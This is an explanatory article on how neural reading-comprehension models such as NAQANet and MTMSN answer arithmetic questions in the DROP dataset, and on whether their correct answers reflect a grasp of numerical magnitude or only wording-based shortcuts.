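# Numerical reasoning shortcuts in neural reading-comprehension models

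## Arithmetic questions about a passage, and what counts as knowing a number's size

In machine reading comprehension, a computer program receives a passage of text and must answer a question about it. Some questions call for arithmetic. For example, the passage might give the years of two battles, and the question might ask how many years lay between them. From 2019 onwards, researchers published neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) that answered a fair share of such questions correctly. But a network, or model, can do this without representing how large the numbers are. The wording often indicates which number to subtract from which, and a model that follows the wording can leave the subtraction to an ordinary calculator. Researchers call relying on the wording in this way a shortcut.

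### Reading comprehension and the DROP dataset

Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, sort reading-comprehension datasets by the form of the answer. The model copies a stretch of text from the passage, picks one of several options, fills a gap in a sentence, or writes freely. In SQuAD, a widely used dataset from 2016, the model copies its answer from the passage. By 2019 systems had matched human scores on SQuAD, but those scores overstated how well the systems could read. For example, one SQuAD question is about what a geologist must find to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. A sentence in the passage begins with "Finding the key bed" and continues in nearly the same words as the question, so a model can pick out "the key bed" by matching words.

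Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed *DROP* to be harder than earlier datasets. The name stands for discrete reasoning over paragraphs, where "discrete" refers to operations such as adding, counting and sorting. They write that the new questions remove the "paraphrase-and-entity-typing shortcuts" of earlier datasets, which let a model find an answer by spotting a reworded sentence or picking out a name or date of the right type.

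Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages that narrate a sequence of events and contain many numbers. Summaries of American football games and history articles worked best, and the researchers added a sample of other passages with at least twenty numbers each, bringing the total to about 7,000. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw five passages at a time and wrote at least twelve questions with answers. BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model, ran in the background as they wrote, and they could submit only questions that it got wrong. The workers wrote 96,567 questions, which the researchers split randomly by passage into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

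BiDAF can only copy text from the passage, so the BiDAF filter screened out questions that copying could solve. It could not screen out questions that a model with a calculator could solve from the wording, because BiDAF cannot do arithmetic.

The training data also give only the final answer to each question. If the answer is 10, the data don't show whether the worker subtracted or counted, or which two numbers differ by 10. A model has to infer the method from the answer, and it may learn one that no worker had in mind.

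To see what kinds of reasoning the questions call for, Dua and colleagues labelled a sample of 350 by hand. The numerical types look like this:

| Type | Share | A question from DROP | What the passage gives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | "How many more dollars was the Untitled (1981) painting sold for" than its estimate? | A sale at $16.3 million; a high estimate of $12 million | 4,300,000 |
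| Comparison | 18.2% | "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?" | Castile in 1517; Barcelona in May 1518 | Castile |
| Counting | 16.5% | "How many ethnicities had less than 10000 people?" | Macedonians 338,358; Serbs 14,298; Turks 8,595; Bosniaks 7,585; Vlachs 2,557 | 3 |
| Addition | 11.7% | "What year did the Great Turkish War end?" | A 15-year war that started in 1683 | 1698 |
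| Sorting | 11.7% | "How many yards was the longest field goal?" | Field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards | 53 |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | "How many adherents were left after the establishment of the Bulgarian Exarchate?" | Some 60,000 adherents; a loss of some 75% | 15,000 |

A question can have more than one label, so the shares in the full list, which also includes types such as selecting a name (19.4%), add up to 126%. With a sample of only 350 questions, each share could be off by a few percentage points. The categories are also looser than their names suggest. Dua and colleagues illustrate addition with a date, the day after 2 March 1992. Still, about two thirds of the answers in the training set are numerical.

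Some questions also require a fact from outside the passage. One passage in Hugging Face's online copy of DROP describes a 23-yard field goal by the Detroit Lions and a 38-yard field goal by the Tampa Bay Buccaneers that tied the game. The question is "How many points did the buccaneers need to tie in the first?" The answer is 3, because a field goal in American football is worth three points regardless of distance.

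### The two scores and the first results

DROP uses two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that match the reference answer after minor clean-up, such as dropping "the". F1 measures the overlap between the words of the two answers, so a partly correct name gets partial credit. Under the F1 rule Dua and colleagues set for numbers, a wrong number scores zero whatever other words match. If the right answer is 53, then 52 and 5,000 both score zero, so neither EM nor F1 measures how close a wrong number is. That is reasonable for marking arithmetic but odd in a test that people cite as evidence of number sense.

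The scoring program can also mark correct answers wrong. When Hugging Face added DROP to its public ranking of language models, most models scored below 10 F1. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard* team traced the low scores to the program. If a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the program failed to recognise the 10 as a number and marked it wrong. The test harness also treated a full stop as the end of the answer, which cut 12.25 down to 12. The team removed DROP from the ranking. A low DROP score is therefore not reliable evidence of weak numerical skill until someone has checked the raw answers.

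The first results, from 2019, were far below human performance. Dua and colleagues answered 560 of the test questions themselves and scored 96.4 F1. BiDAF scored 27.5 after training on DROP. BERT, a pretrained language model that led on SQuAD at the time, scored 32.7.

Much of the gap in BERT's score comes from the form of its output rather than from its arithmetic. In this set-up BERT, like BiDAF, could only copy answers from the passage, and 45% of the training questions have answers that can't be copied from it. On the development set, BERT scored 70.1 F1 when the answer was a single stretch of text and 14.8 when it was a number. Dua and colleagues then built NAQANet, a reading-comprehension network with extra output parts for counting and for adding and subtracting numbers from the passage. It reached 47.0 F1 on the test set, and 44.2 on the development questions with numerical answers.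 This was a real advance on the benchmark, but the change was that the network could now express a sum, which a model can do well or badly whether or not it has a sense of size.

They also trained a network on the questions alone, without the passages. It reached only 8.6 F1, which they cautiously took as a sign that DROP had few of the giveaway patterns found in other datasets. However, Ho and colleagues cite later work in which leading DROP models relied on spurious patterns.

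These figures are now out of date. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6 F1 on DROP for a general-purpose language model given three worked examples in its prompt, which is not far from the human score. The early models remain worth studying because one can see which numbers the network used in its arithmetic and what it did with them.

### Numerals, magnitudes and numeracy

*Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) defines a number as a mathematical object with a specific magnitude, and a numeral as its symbol. For example, "53" and "fifty-three" are numerals for the same number, and its magnitude is how large it is. A model receives numerals, and whether it can infer magnitudes from them has to be tested.

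Numeracy is the ability to represent magnitudes and use them, for instance to compare two numbers. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the example that a numerate reader must recognize that "23" stands for more than "twenty-two", although the two numerals share no characters. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, divides numeracy into two abilities. The first is mapping a numeral to a representation that preserves its order relative to other numbers, its magnitude, and its equivalence to other spellings, so that 0.5, ½ and 50% are treated as equal. The second is carrying out arithmetic procedures correctly. A system can have the second ability without the first, as a pocket calculator arguably does. In NAQANet, the network chooses which numbers to add or subtract, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Correct totals are therefore not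 evidence that the network can calculate, and it remains open whether it maps numerals to magnitudes when it chooses the numbers.

### What a correct answer might draw on

The football passage behind the longest-field-goal question gives a model much information besides the magnitude of the numbers. It mentions field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards, touchdown passes of 91 and 29 yards, a 1-yard run and an 80-yard punt return. Wallace and colleagues report that NAQANet correctly answered 53.

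The surrounding words can help a model choose the right numerals. "Field goal" appears next to four of them, which rules out the 91 and the 80. In the painting question from the table, the words alone can be enough. The passage has "sold" near $16.3 million and "estimate" near $12 million, and the question is how much *more* the sale brought than the estimate. A model that has learned to add the figure near "sold" and subtract the figure near "estimate" will answer correctly, whatever the two figures are.

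A model may also have learned something about a particular numeral or kind of numeral, such as that a four-digit numeral beginning with 19 is probably a year. In the scientific papers that Spithourakis and Riedel studied, the 6334 in "NGC 6334" is a label from a catalogue of astronomical objects, and its magnitude means nothing. When they gave a language model several ways of predicting numerals, it mostly used a memorised list for whole numbers with a special function, such as years and typical drug doses. In DROP, a model could learn that "53" is often the answer when a question contains "longest field goal", much as it might learn that "Paris" goes with "capital", without learning anything about the size of 53.

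Models can also blend a number's identity with its magnitude. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that "911" can be a quantity or just a string of digits. The study had six language models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. It compared the ratings with the distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale and with the number of characters one must change to turn one numeral into the other. By the character measure, 100 and 200 are close. The two measures together accounted for about 73% of the variation in the ratings, the numerical one alone for about 61% and the character one alone for about 21%. So a model may treat two numerals as similar because they are spelled similarly.

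Order is a further kind of information, and the football question requires it once the wording has narrowed the candidates. To represent the order of the four distances, a model needs an internal quantity that is greater whenever the distance is greater. Ranks would be enough, because replacing 21, 24, 33 and 53 with 1, 2, 3 and 4 doesn't change which field goal is longest.

Exact sizes carry more information than order. The longest field goal beat the next longest by 20 yards, a figure that cannbe worked out from the ranks 4 and 3. A model that has the exact sizes can also work out the order. In practice, a model's information about size is often approximate, and the order may then be recoverable even when the size estimates are too rough to give it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, estimated the sizes of two numbers from the internal states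 of several language models. When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, the estimates were too rough to rank them better than chance. For several of the models, a separate test on the same kind of internal states could still often identify the larger number.

NAQANet answered the Great Turkish War question with 1668, which is 1683 minus 15, so the war would have ended fifteen years before it started. One error proves little, but this is the error one would expect from a model that selected the right two numerals without checking whether the result came after the start. For any correct answer, it therefore matters whether the model used the words, the identity or kind of the numerals, their order, or their exact size.

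### When a rule is a shortcut

Test scores alone are not enough to settle this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a toy example, a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but was reduced to guessing when the shapes switched places, because it had learned location. A rule about location and a rule about shape would get the same score as long as the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. DROP has this problem because its test set is a random share of the same collection as its training set.

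Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Ho and colleagues define it as a statistical pattern that brings high performance without all the intended knowledge. The two definitions agree on most examples, but they may not agree on the painting question. If the sale price is changed to $50 million, the rule "add the sale, subtract the estimate" still gives the right answer, so the rule transfers to new numbers even though it involves no knowledge of their size.

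Judging numeracy requires Ho and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a rule that earns the score without the ability that people take the score to show. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the claim being made about the model. The painting rule is a legitimate way to find the two figures a question refers to, but it is a shortcut if the claim is that the model understands how large $16.3 million is, and the correct answer is then no evidence for that claim.

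## How a model answers by assigning signs and count classes

NAQANet, the network that Dua and colleagues built for DROP, can produce an answer in four ways. It can copy a span (a stretch of text) from the passage, copy a span from the question, pick a count from 0 to 9, or give every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero and have a calculator add up the signed numbers. Dua and colleagues started from QANet, an existing network that could only copy spans from the passage, and replaced its single output part, or head, with four. Several later DROP models have the same design.

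In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the passage contains the words "Superbowl XXXI occurred in 1997 and Superbowl XXXVII occurred in 2003", and the question is how many years Super Bowl XXXVII occurred after Super Bowl XXXI. The right calculation is 2003 − 1997 = 6.

### From words to signs

The network first turns each word of the passage and the question into a vector, which is a list of values. Part of the vector comes from GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors based on which words tend to occur together in a large collection of text. The rest comes from a small network that processes the word's characters. Numerals go through the same steps, so "2003" is treated as a four-character word. Wallace and colleagues note that NAQANet has no component for representing magnitude or for comparing numbers explicitly. Any information the later layers receive about a number's size must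 come from these word vectors.

Encoding layers then blend each word's vector with its context. Some combine neighbouring words, while others use attention, a weighted average over all the words, with weights that the network computes. One attention layer adds information from the question. After this stage, the vector at the position of "2003" can encode that a Super Bowl took place then, that it was number XXXVII, and that the question is about how long it came after another event.

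The sign head works from these vectors. Dua and colleagues pass the encoded text through three further blocks of layers, and for arithmetic through a fourth. At the position of each number they take the output of the first block and the output of the fourth and join them into one vector, written hᵢ for the i-th number in the passage. A small two-layer network, abbreviated FFN for "feed-forward network", turns hᵢ into three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

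P(plus), P(minus), P(zero) for number i = softmax(FFN(hᵢ))

Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the scores for 2003 are 3.1 for plus, 0 for minus and 0.4 for zero. The powers are about 22.2, 1 and 1.5, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. With similar invented figures for 1997, the sign head's output looks like this:

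| Number | Plus | Minus | Zero | Sign chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | minus |
| 2003 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | plus |

Ordinary software does the rest. It treats the signs as coefficients sᵢ, equal to +1, −1 or 0, multiplies each number nᵢ by its coefficient, and adds up the results:

answer = s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … = (−1 × 1997) + (+1 × 2003) = 6

A number assigned a zero does not count towards the answer. To subtract one number from another in a football report with twenty numbers, the model must assign one plus, one minus and eighteen zeros.

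The network uses the values 1997 and 2003 only in this last step. Before that, it treats them as two words in context, which is why Wallace and colleagues hold that NAQANet doesn't need numeracy to answer addition and subtraction questions.

### Counts and the choice of answer type

The count head does not go through the passage keeping a tally. It condenses the whole passage into a single vector, h^P, which is a weighted average of the vectors at all the word positions, and then chooses among ten classes:

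P(0), P(1), …, P(9) = softmax(FFN(h^P))

The count classes are labels with no built-in order. The formula does not encode that 3 lies between 2 and 4, so when the right count is 3, training treats an answer of 4 as no better than an answer of 9. This head cannot output counts of ten or more.

On the DROP question about ethnicities with fewer than 10,000 people, NAQANet answered 2 instead of 3. A person would compare each population with 10,000 and count the ones below it. The count head has no separate step for either operation, so any comparing and counting would have to happen implicitly in earlier layers.

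A final softmax decides which head gets to answer. Its inputs are h^P and a similar summary of the question, h^Q:

P(answer type) = softmax(FFN(h^P, h^Q))

For the Super Bowl question, the probabilities might be 0.80 for arithmetic, 0.12 for a count, 0.06 for a passage span and 0.02 for a question span. NAQANet picks the most likely answer type, then the best answer of that type. If a count had been most likely, the model would not have used the signs, however confident the sign head was. It could still have answered 6 by picking class 6, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model subtracted two years or chose a count class.

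### Training from answers alone

DROP's training data give an answer, such as 6, but not the subtraction that produces it. So before training, Dua and colleagues search for every way the model's four heads could produce the right answer: each matching span, the matching count class, and each assignment of signs that gives the right total.

Trying every sign assignment is not feasible, because twenty numbers with three possible signs each allow 3²⁰ assignments, about 3.5 billion. Dua and colleagues restrict the search to expressions with two numbers. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs, which give 190 sums and, because either number can come first, 380 differences. A computer can check these 570 candidates instantly. Their released data-loading program uses at most two numbers per expression by default and searches only whole numbers.

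Training then raises the total probability of everything the search turned up:

P(right answer) = sum over answer types of P(type) × P(right answer, given that type)

For the arithmetic type, the probability of the right answer given that type is the sum of the probabilities of all the expressions found. Each expression's probability is the product of the probabilities of the signs assigned to every number in the passage, including numbers assigned a zero. Researchers call this method maximum marginal likelihood.

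The weakness of the method shows up as soon as the passage contains a few more numbers. Suppose the Super Bowl passage also mentions 8, 14 and 20. Three differences now equal 6:

- 2003 − 1997
- 14 − 8
- 20 − 14

Only 2003 − 1997 answers the question. The other two expressions are spurious, meaning they give the right answer from the wrong numbers. Count class 6 also gives the right answer, and the training objective rewards all four equally.

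This objective also favours some routes over others from the start. A completely undecided, untrained network would assign a probability of 1/4 to each answer type, 1/10 to each count class and 1/3 to each sign. The expression 2003 − 1997 requires the right sign on all five numbers, so its probability is 1/4 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 972. Each spurious difference has the same probability. Count class 6 has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 1 in 40. Each route's share of the adjustment is proportional to its current probability, so about 89% of the first adjustment favours count class 6 and less than 4% favours the correct subtraction. The imbalance would be far greater in a passage with twenty numbers.

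Other questions counteract this. Many questions that begin "How many years after" have answers above 9, which no count class can supply. The coincidences also vary from passage to passage, while the correct expressions all put a plus on the later event's year and a minus on the earlier one's. Learning this pattern raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer on thousands of questions. The network can apply the pattern from the wording alone, as it can with the rule for the painting's sale price and estimate.

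### How common spurious expressions are

Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) give an example from DROP in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*. The question is how many yards longer Rob Bironas' longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. Bironas' longest was 40 yards and Carney's was 36, so the answer is 4. The passage also mentions a 41-yard touchdown pass and a 37-yard field goal, and 41 − 37 is also 4. They searched two-number expressions, including numbers from the question and a few predefined constants, and reached the right answer for 93% of the development questions. Across the DROP questions with numerical answers that they used, the search found an average of 8.2 expressions per question, with a median of 3.

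Small answers are the most likely to match the difference between a wrong pair of numbers by coincidence. Twenty different whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 60 would contain, on average, about six pairs that differ by exactly 6. Such coincidences are less likely with large answers. *Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question about how many more Chinese than European nationals live in Bangkok. The answer, 7,552, is 55,893 − 48,341, and another pair of numbers in the passage is unlikely to differ by the same amount.

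Andor and colleagues found that 36% of the training answers their model could reach had two or more derivations, and that these answers had about six each on average. At the start of training, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the alternatives. After four passes through the data, it typically put 95–99% on one of them, though this does not show that the derivation was the right one.

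Dua and colleagues examined derivations by hand from a different kind of system, one that translates each question into a formal query and runs it on a table extracted from the passage. In a sample of 60 questions, only 8 had any query that reflected the question's meaning. For the other 52, the system had only spurious queries to learn from. This spurious rate is probably much higher than the sign head's, because the tables often lacked the information needed to answer the question.

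Min and colleagues raise two objections to maximum marginal likelihood. First, a model can satisfy the objective by putting the probability on any subset of the derivations, even one made up entirely of spurious ones. Second, training rewards the total probability across derivations, but at test time the model has to choose a single one. They propose training only on the derivation to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. (The "EM" in their title stands for expectation–maximization, a standard family of training methods, not exact match.) The danger is that the model starts with a wrong derivation and then reinforces it.

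The change helped a great deal. In *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) compared training methods on DROP. On questions with numerical answers, maximum marginal likelihood reached 55.6 F1, Min and colleagues' method 68.7, and Shao and colleagues' own method 70.3. Their method adds a second network to reconstruct the question from a derivation, and trains the answering model on the derivation from which the question is easiest to reconstruct. This should work for the Super Bowl question, because "How many years after Superbowl XXXI" is easier to reconstruct from the two years than from 14 − 8. The method can also separate two mentions of the same number. In one example, the year 1876 appears both as the start of the Battle of Powder River and as the date of an event during it, and only the first is relevant.

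These gains are large for a change in training alone, so spurious expressions must have been hurting performance substantially. But the change works by matching the expression more closely to the wording of the question. A model can get better at choosing 2003 − 1997 over 14 − 8 without getting better at telling which of two numbers is larger.

### When the signs do not fit together

The sign head decides on each number separately. The vector for 1997 contains information from the rest of the passage, but the sign that 2003 receives has no influence on the sign that 1997 receives. Suppose the network is confident that 1997 needs a minus and undecided about 2003:

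| Number | Plus | Minus | Zero | Sign chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 | minus |
| 2003 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | zero |

The calculator returns −1997. Every expression in NAQANet's training had two numbers, but nothing at test time requires a second one.

Andor and colleagues report an error of this kind. On the Bangkok question, NAQANet answered −55,893 because it assigned a minus to the number of Chinese nationals, which should have had a plus, and a zero to every other number.

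Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, address the problem by judging whole expressions. Their model, MTMSN, uses BERT as its encoder and has a sign head much like NAQANet's. Instead of accepting the likeliest sign for each number, it keeps the three likeliest expressions and passes them to a further part of the network, the reranker. For each candidate, the reranker takes the vectors of the numbers involved, adds to each a vector that stands for its sign, averages them with learned weights, and combines the result with summaries of the question and the passage. A softmax then gives each candidate a second probability. MTMSN chooses the expression with the highest product of the two. With the sign probabilities from the table above and invented values for the reranker, the correct expression wins:

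| Expression | Probability of its signs | Reranker's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1997 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 2003 − 1997 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.306 |
| 1997 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The reranker does not receive the result of the calculation as input. It can learn that a minus without a plus is a bad combination, but it cannot directly check that −1997 is negative or that 6 is a plausible number of years. Its training labels come from the search for expressions that give the right answer, so a spurious candidate such as 14 − 8 would be labeled correct.

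When Hu and colleagues removed reranking from the larger version of MTMSN, exact match on the development set fell modestly, from 76.7 to 74.9.

### Adding "100 minus n"

Many DROP passages report census figures, and many questions ask what percentage of residents were not in a given group. If 22.5% were German, the percentage who were not is 100 − 22.5 = 77.5. NAQANet's sign head can't produce this expression, because the passage doesn't contain the number 100. MTMSN adds a separate head, much simpler than its reranker, that gives each number a probability that the answer is 100 minus that number. Removing this head lowered exact match from 76.7 to 67.2, about five times the loss from removing the reranker.

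MTMSN used the "100 minus n" head for 11.5% of the development questions and answered 96.3% of those correctly. This is its highest accuracy on any answer type, because the word "not" next to a percentage is a strong cue and the model has to find only one number.

Hu and colleagues also counted how many training questions each set of answer types could reach, and trained the smaller version of MTMSN with each set:

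| Answer types allowed | Training questions with at least one derivation | F1 on the development set |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 56.4% | 38.9 |
| Spans, sums and differences | 91.7% | 59.2 |
| The same, with counts | 94.4% | 63.6 |
| The same, with "100 minus n" | 97.9% | 72.8 |

In the last row, adding "100 minus n" made only another 3.5% of the training questions reachable, yet the full model uses this head for 11.5% of the development questions, and F1 rose by 9.2 points. Most of the questions that need "100 minus n" probably already had some other derivation. A few of these derivations would have been legitimate, for example when a passage gives the percentage of families as well as that of non-families. The rest would have been coincidences, and a model without the right head had to learn from them. Similarly, counts added only 2.7% to the reachable questions, although MTMSN uses the count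 head for 13.4%. A count of 3 is easy to match with a difference between two unrelated numbers. A missing answer type therefore leaves some questions unanswerable and also fills the training data with spurious expressions for others.

Hu and colleagues compared MTMSN with NABERT, a version of NAQANet that uses BERT as its encoder. When the models answered with a sum or difference, NABERT was right 62.0% of the time and MTMSN 78.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that both the reranker and the new "100 minus n" head contributed to the improvement. But NABERT used its sign head for 43.6% of all the questions and MTMSN for only 32.4%, so NABERT's sign head correctly answered about 27% of the development set and MTMSN's about 25%. The "100 minus n" head correctly answered a further 11%. Most of the apparent improvement in the sign head therefore seems to come from percentage questions moving to the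 new head.

### A menu of programs

Andor and colleagues divide the work between network and calculator in the same way, but the network chooses from a set of small programs instead of assigning signs. These include Sum and Diff for two numbers, Sum3 for three, and Diff100, which subtracts a number from 100. Other programs copy a span, join two spans, or return a fixed answer (yes, no, unknown, or a digit from 0 to 9). The model again answers counting questions by choosing from a list. When asked how many field goals a player named Stover kicked, it selects the fixed answer 4.

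The model scores each program together with its arguments. For an operation on two numbers, it takes the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ at their positions, along with the products of their corresponding entries, and computes

score = w · MLP(hᵢ, hⱼ, hᵢ ∘ hⱼ)

MLP is another small feed-forward network, ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and w is a list of weights specific to each operation, such as Sum or Diff. A single softmax over all the programs turns their scores into probabilities, and a calculator runs the most probable program. For the Bangkok question, that was Diff(55893, 48341), which gives 7,552.

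Diff needs two arguments, so a lone minus can't occur. The model can still put the arguments in the wrong order and get a negative result, although in the Bangkok question the words "more Chinese nationals … than European nationals" indicate the right order.

With spans, fixed answers, Sum and Diff, the model scored 66.5 exact match on the development set. NAQANet, with roughly the same types of answer, scored 46.8 in Andor and colleagues' table. Most of that gap probably comes from BERT. Hu and colleagues' NABERT, which uses BERT but predicts each sign separately, reached 64.6, about 2 points lower. The comparison is loose because the two teams trained their models independently, but it agrees with the reranking result, in which making the signs fit together added about 2 points.

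Adding Diff100 raised the score from 66.5 to 75.5. Andor and colleagues also calculated a ceiling for each set of programs, the score a model would get if it always picked a correct program when one existed. Diff100 raised the ceiling by 8.7 points and the model's score by 9.0, while Sum3 raised them by 1.4 and 1.2. In both cases the model gained about as much as the new program made possible, as one would expect if it already found the relevant numbers well and lacked only the expression to put them in.

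The same held on the Illinois dataset, which has 562 short, school-level arithmetic problems. About half of them need multiplication or division. With only addition and subtraction, the model solved 48.6% of the problems. Adding the two missing operations raised this to 74.0%, and also training on DROP raised it to 83.2%, even though DROP gave the model no examples of multiplication or division. The network had to learn only when the wording calls for multiplication, not how to multiply, and a few hundred examples were enough for that.

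### Where NAQANet's gains came from

Dua and colleagues report what NAQANet's own heads contribute. In their results table, QANet with passage spans only has an exact match of 27.5 on the development set. Below it are rows labelled "+ Q Span" (25.9), "+ Count" (30.1) and "+ Add/Sub" (43.1), and then the complete model (46.2). Despite the plus signs, the rows can't each add a head to the row above, because the "+ Add/Sub" row would then have all four heads and be the complete model, and it scores 3 points less.

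More likely, each row adds one head to plain QANet. The documentation of AllenNLP, the software library that includes NAQANet, is consistent with this reading, since the model accepts a list of the "answering abilities" to use. On this reading, the sign head alone raises the score by 15.6 points and the count head alone by 2.6, while the question-span head alone lowers it by 1.6, a difference small enough to be chance. All three together raise it by 18.7, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because each head handles questions for which the others would have had to learn spurious derivations.

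Whichever way one reads the rows, the sign head accounts for most of the improvement. It allowed the model to express answers that QANet had no means of giving. The same holds for the next large step, which Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NumNet*, took when they needed a stronger baseline for a model of their own that compares numbers explicitly. They made four changes to NAQANet and called the result NAQANet+:

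- It can use decimals such as 2.5, where NAQANet could only use whole numbers.
- It treats every passage as if it also contained the number 100, so the sign head can produce 100 − 25.
- When the answer appears in both the question and the passage, training credits only the passage span.
- The training set includes extra copies of either-or questions with the two options in reverse order.

Exact match on the whole development set rose from 46.2 to about 61. Ran and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time. They scored each version on questions with numerical answers and, separately, on comparison questions, which crowd workers had rewritten because the first option was too often the right one:

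| Model | Exact match, numerical answers | Exact match, comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet+ | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| Without the added 100 | 52.5 | 68.6 |
| Without decimals | 45.8 | 66.9 |
| Without the preference for passage spans | 66.5 | 64.1 |
| Without the reversed either-or questions | 67.1 | 65.3 |

Exact match on numerical answers drops by 14.4 points without the added 100 and by 21.1 points without decimals. The two losses overlap, because an expression such as 100 − 12.6 needs both. Without decimals, the model scores almost as low on numerical answers as the original NAQANet, which scored 44.0.

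The two changes hardly helped on comparison questions, which should also have benefited if the model had gained a better grasp of size. The added 100 made a difference of half a point there, and decimals made a difference of 2.2 points, some of which may reflect comparisons between percentages with decimals in them. Changes to the training signal helped more on comparison questions but made almost no difference to numerical answers. The big gains on numerical answers came from expressions that the model could not produce before.

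Even with all four changes, NAQANet+ could fail at an easy comparison. In one passage, 10.1% of a city's residents were under 18 and 56.2% were between 18 and 24. Asked which group was larger, the model answered "under the age of 18", and it gave the same answer when Ran and colleagues changed "larger" to "smaller".

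## Which questions can be answered without comparing numbers

NAQANet+ gave the same answer when asked which age group was larger and which was smaller. Answering both correctly requires recognising that 56.2 is more than 10.1. The Super Bowl question also involves two numbers, but a model can answer it without working out which year is later. Only questions that require a comparison, like the one about age groups, can test for numeracy. They aren't always easy to recognise, because some subtraction questions require a comparison and some questions containing the word "most" don't.

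### The argument that words are enough

Wallace and colleagues argue in an appendix that NAQANet's sign head can put a plus on 2003 and a minus on 1997 because of the words around each year, "without understanding the magnitude of the two years". They make a similar point about counting, where the model "only needs to output the correct 10-way classification value". *MarkQA* (2023), which introduces a dataset of harder numerical questions, calls counting by classification "a far cry from actually solving a numerical reasoning problem".

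This argument shows only what would be enough to answer subtraction questions. Wallace and colleagues did not measure how NAQANet chooses its signs on these questions, so the network might represent the size of both years and use it, perhaps to avoid negative answers.

Some evidence suggests that words are enough in practice. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Discrete Reasoning Templates for Natural Language Understanding*, built a system in which no step compares two numbers. It splits a question such as "How many more households are there than married couples living together?" into two simpler questions, one about the number of households and one about the number of couples. A BERT model trained on SQuAD answers each by copying a number from the passage, and software calculates the difference.

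On 52 hand-picked subtraction questions, this system was right 74% of the time, against 86.5% for MTMSN. Five of the 52 had wrong reference answers, and without them the scores are 80% and 89%. On a rougher set of 892 questions that begin "How many more" or "How many fewer", the scores were 64% and 81%. So a procedure that makes no comparison can answer most questions of this type. MTMSN's lead may simply reflect better reading, since it trained on all of DROP, while the part of the smaller system that splits questions learned from only 200 examples.

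### A criterion for sorting questions

Take the words of a passage and its question, and put a blank wherever there is a number. Call this text w, and call the list of numbers that fill the blanks n. A rule r takes w and n and returns an output, which may be a set of signs, a count class or the position of a span. The rule is value-independent if it returns the same output whatever numbers fill the blanks:

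r(w, n) = r(w, n′) for all n and n′

Let c(w, n) be the correct output. For a given output format, a question needs magnitudes if changing only the numbers can change the correct output:

c(w, n) ≠ c(w, n′) for some n and n′

A value-independent rule returns the same output for n and n′, so if the correct outputs differ, the rule is wrong for at least one of them. If the correct output never changes, a rule that always returns it is value-independent and never wrong.

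The new numbers must fit the passage's wording. The painting's price was "well above" the estimate, so changing it to a price below the estimate isn't permitted. If the question repeats a number from the passage, both mentions must change together. Correctness must also be judged by the meaning of the question. When the Super Bowl passage also contained 8 and 14, the spurious expression 14 − 8 gave the right answer, 6. It fails if 14 becomes 15, whereas subtracting the earlier game's year from the later game's year is right for any two years.

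An easy way to apply the criterion is to replace the numbers with letters. If a reader can still give the signs, the class or the position of the span, the question can be answered without knowing the magnitudes. For example, if the painting sold for $a million, well above its high estimate of $b million, it sold for a − b million dollars more than the estimate.

### Applying it to subtraction

Suppose a census passage gives 218,590 people and 79,667 households, and the question is how many more people there are than households. The answer is 218,590 − 79,667 = 138,923. If letters replaced the numbers, the count of people would still get a plus sign and the count of households a minus sign, so the sign head doesn't need magnitudes here. The question's writer had already compared the numbers, and the phrase "more people than households" gives the result.

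An unsigned question, such as "What is the difference between the number of German and the number of Irish residents?", doesn't specify which number to subtract from the other. If there are 300 Germans and 200 Irish, the model should give the German count a plus sign and the Irish count a minus sign. If the counts are swapped, the signs must be swapped too, or the model will answer −100. Choosing the correct signs therefore requires knowing which number is larger, but not the exact size of either.

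Whether a question requires comparing numbers depends on the output format as much as the wording. Al-Negheimish and colleagues' system uses software to take the absolute difference, so it only has to find the two numbers, in either order, and even the unsigned question needs no comparison. A model that has to write out "138,923" itself needs the exact values of both numbers, since almost any change to them changes the correct output.

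General knowledge can also indicate which number is larger. A town nearly always has more people than households, so even an unsigned question about those two numbers can be answered from the words alone.

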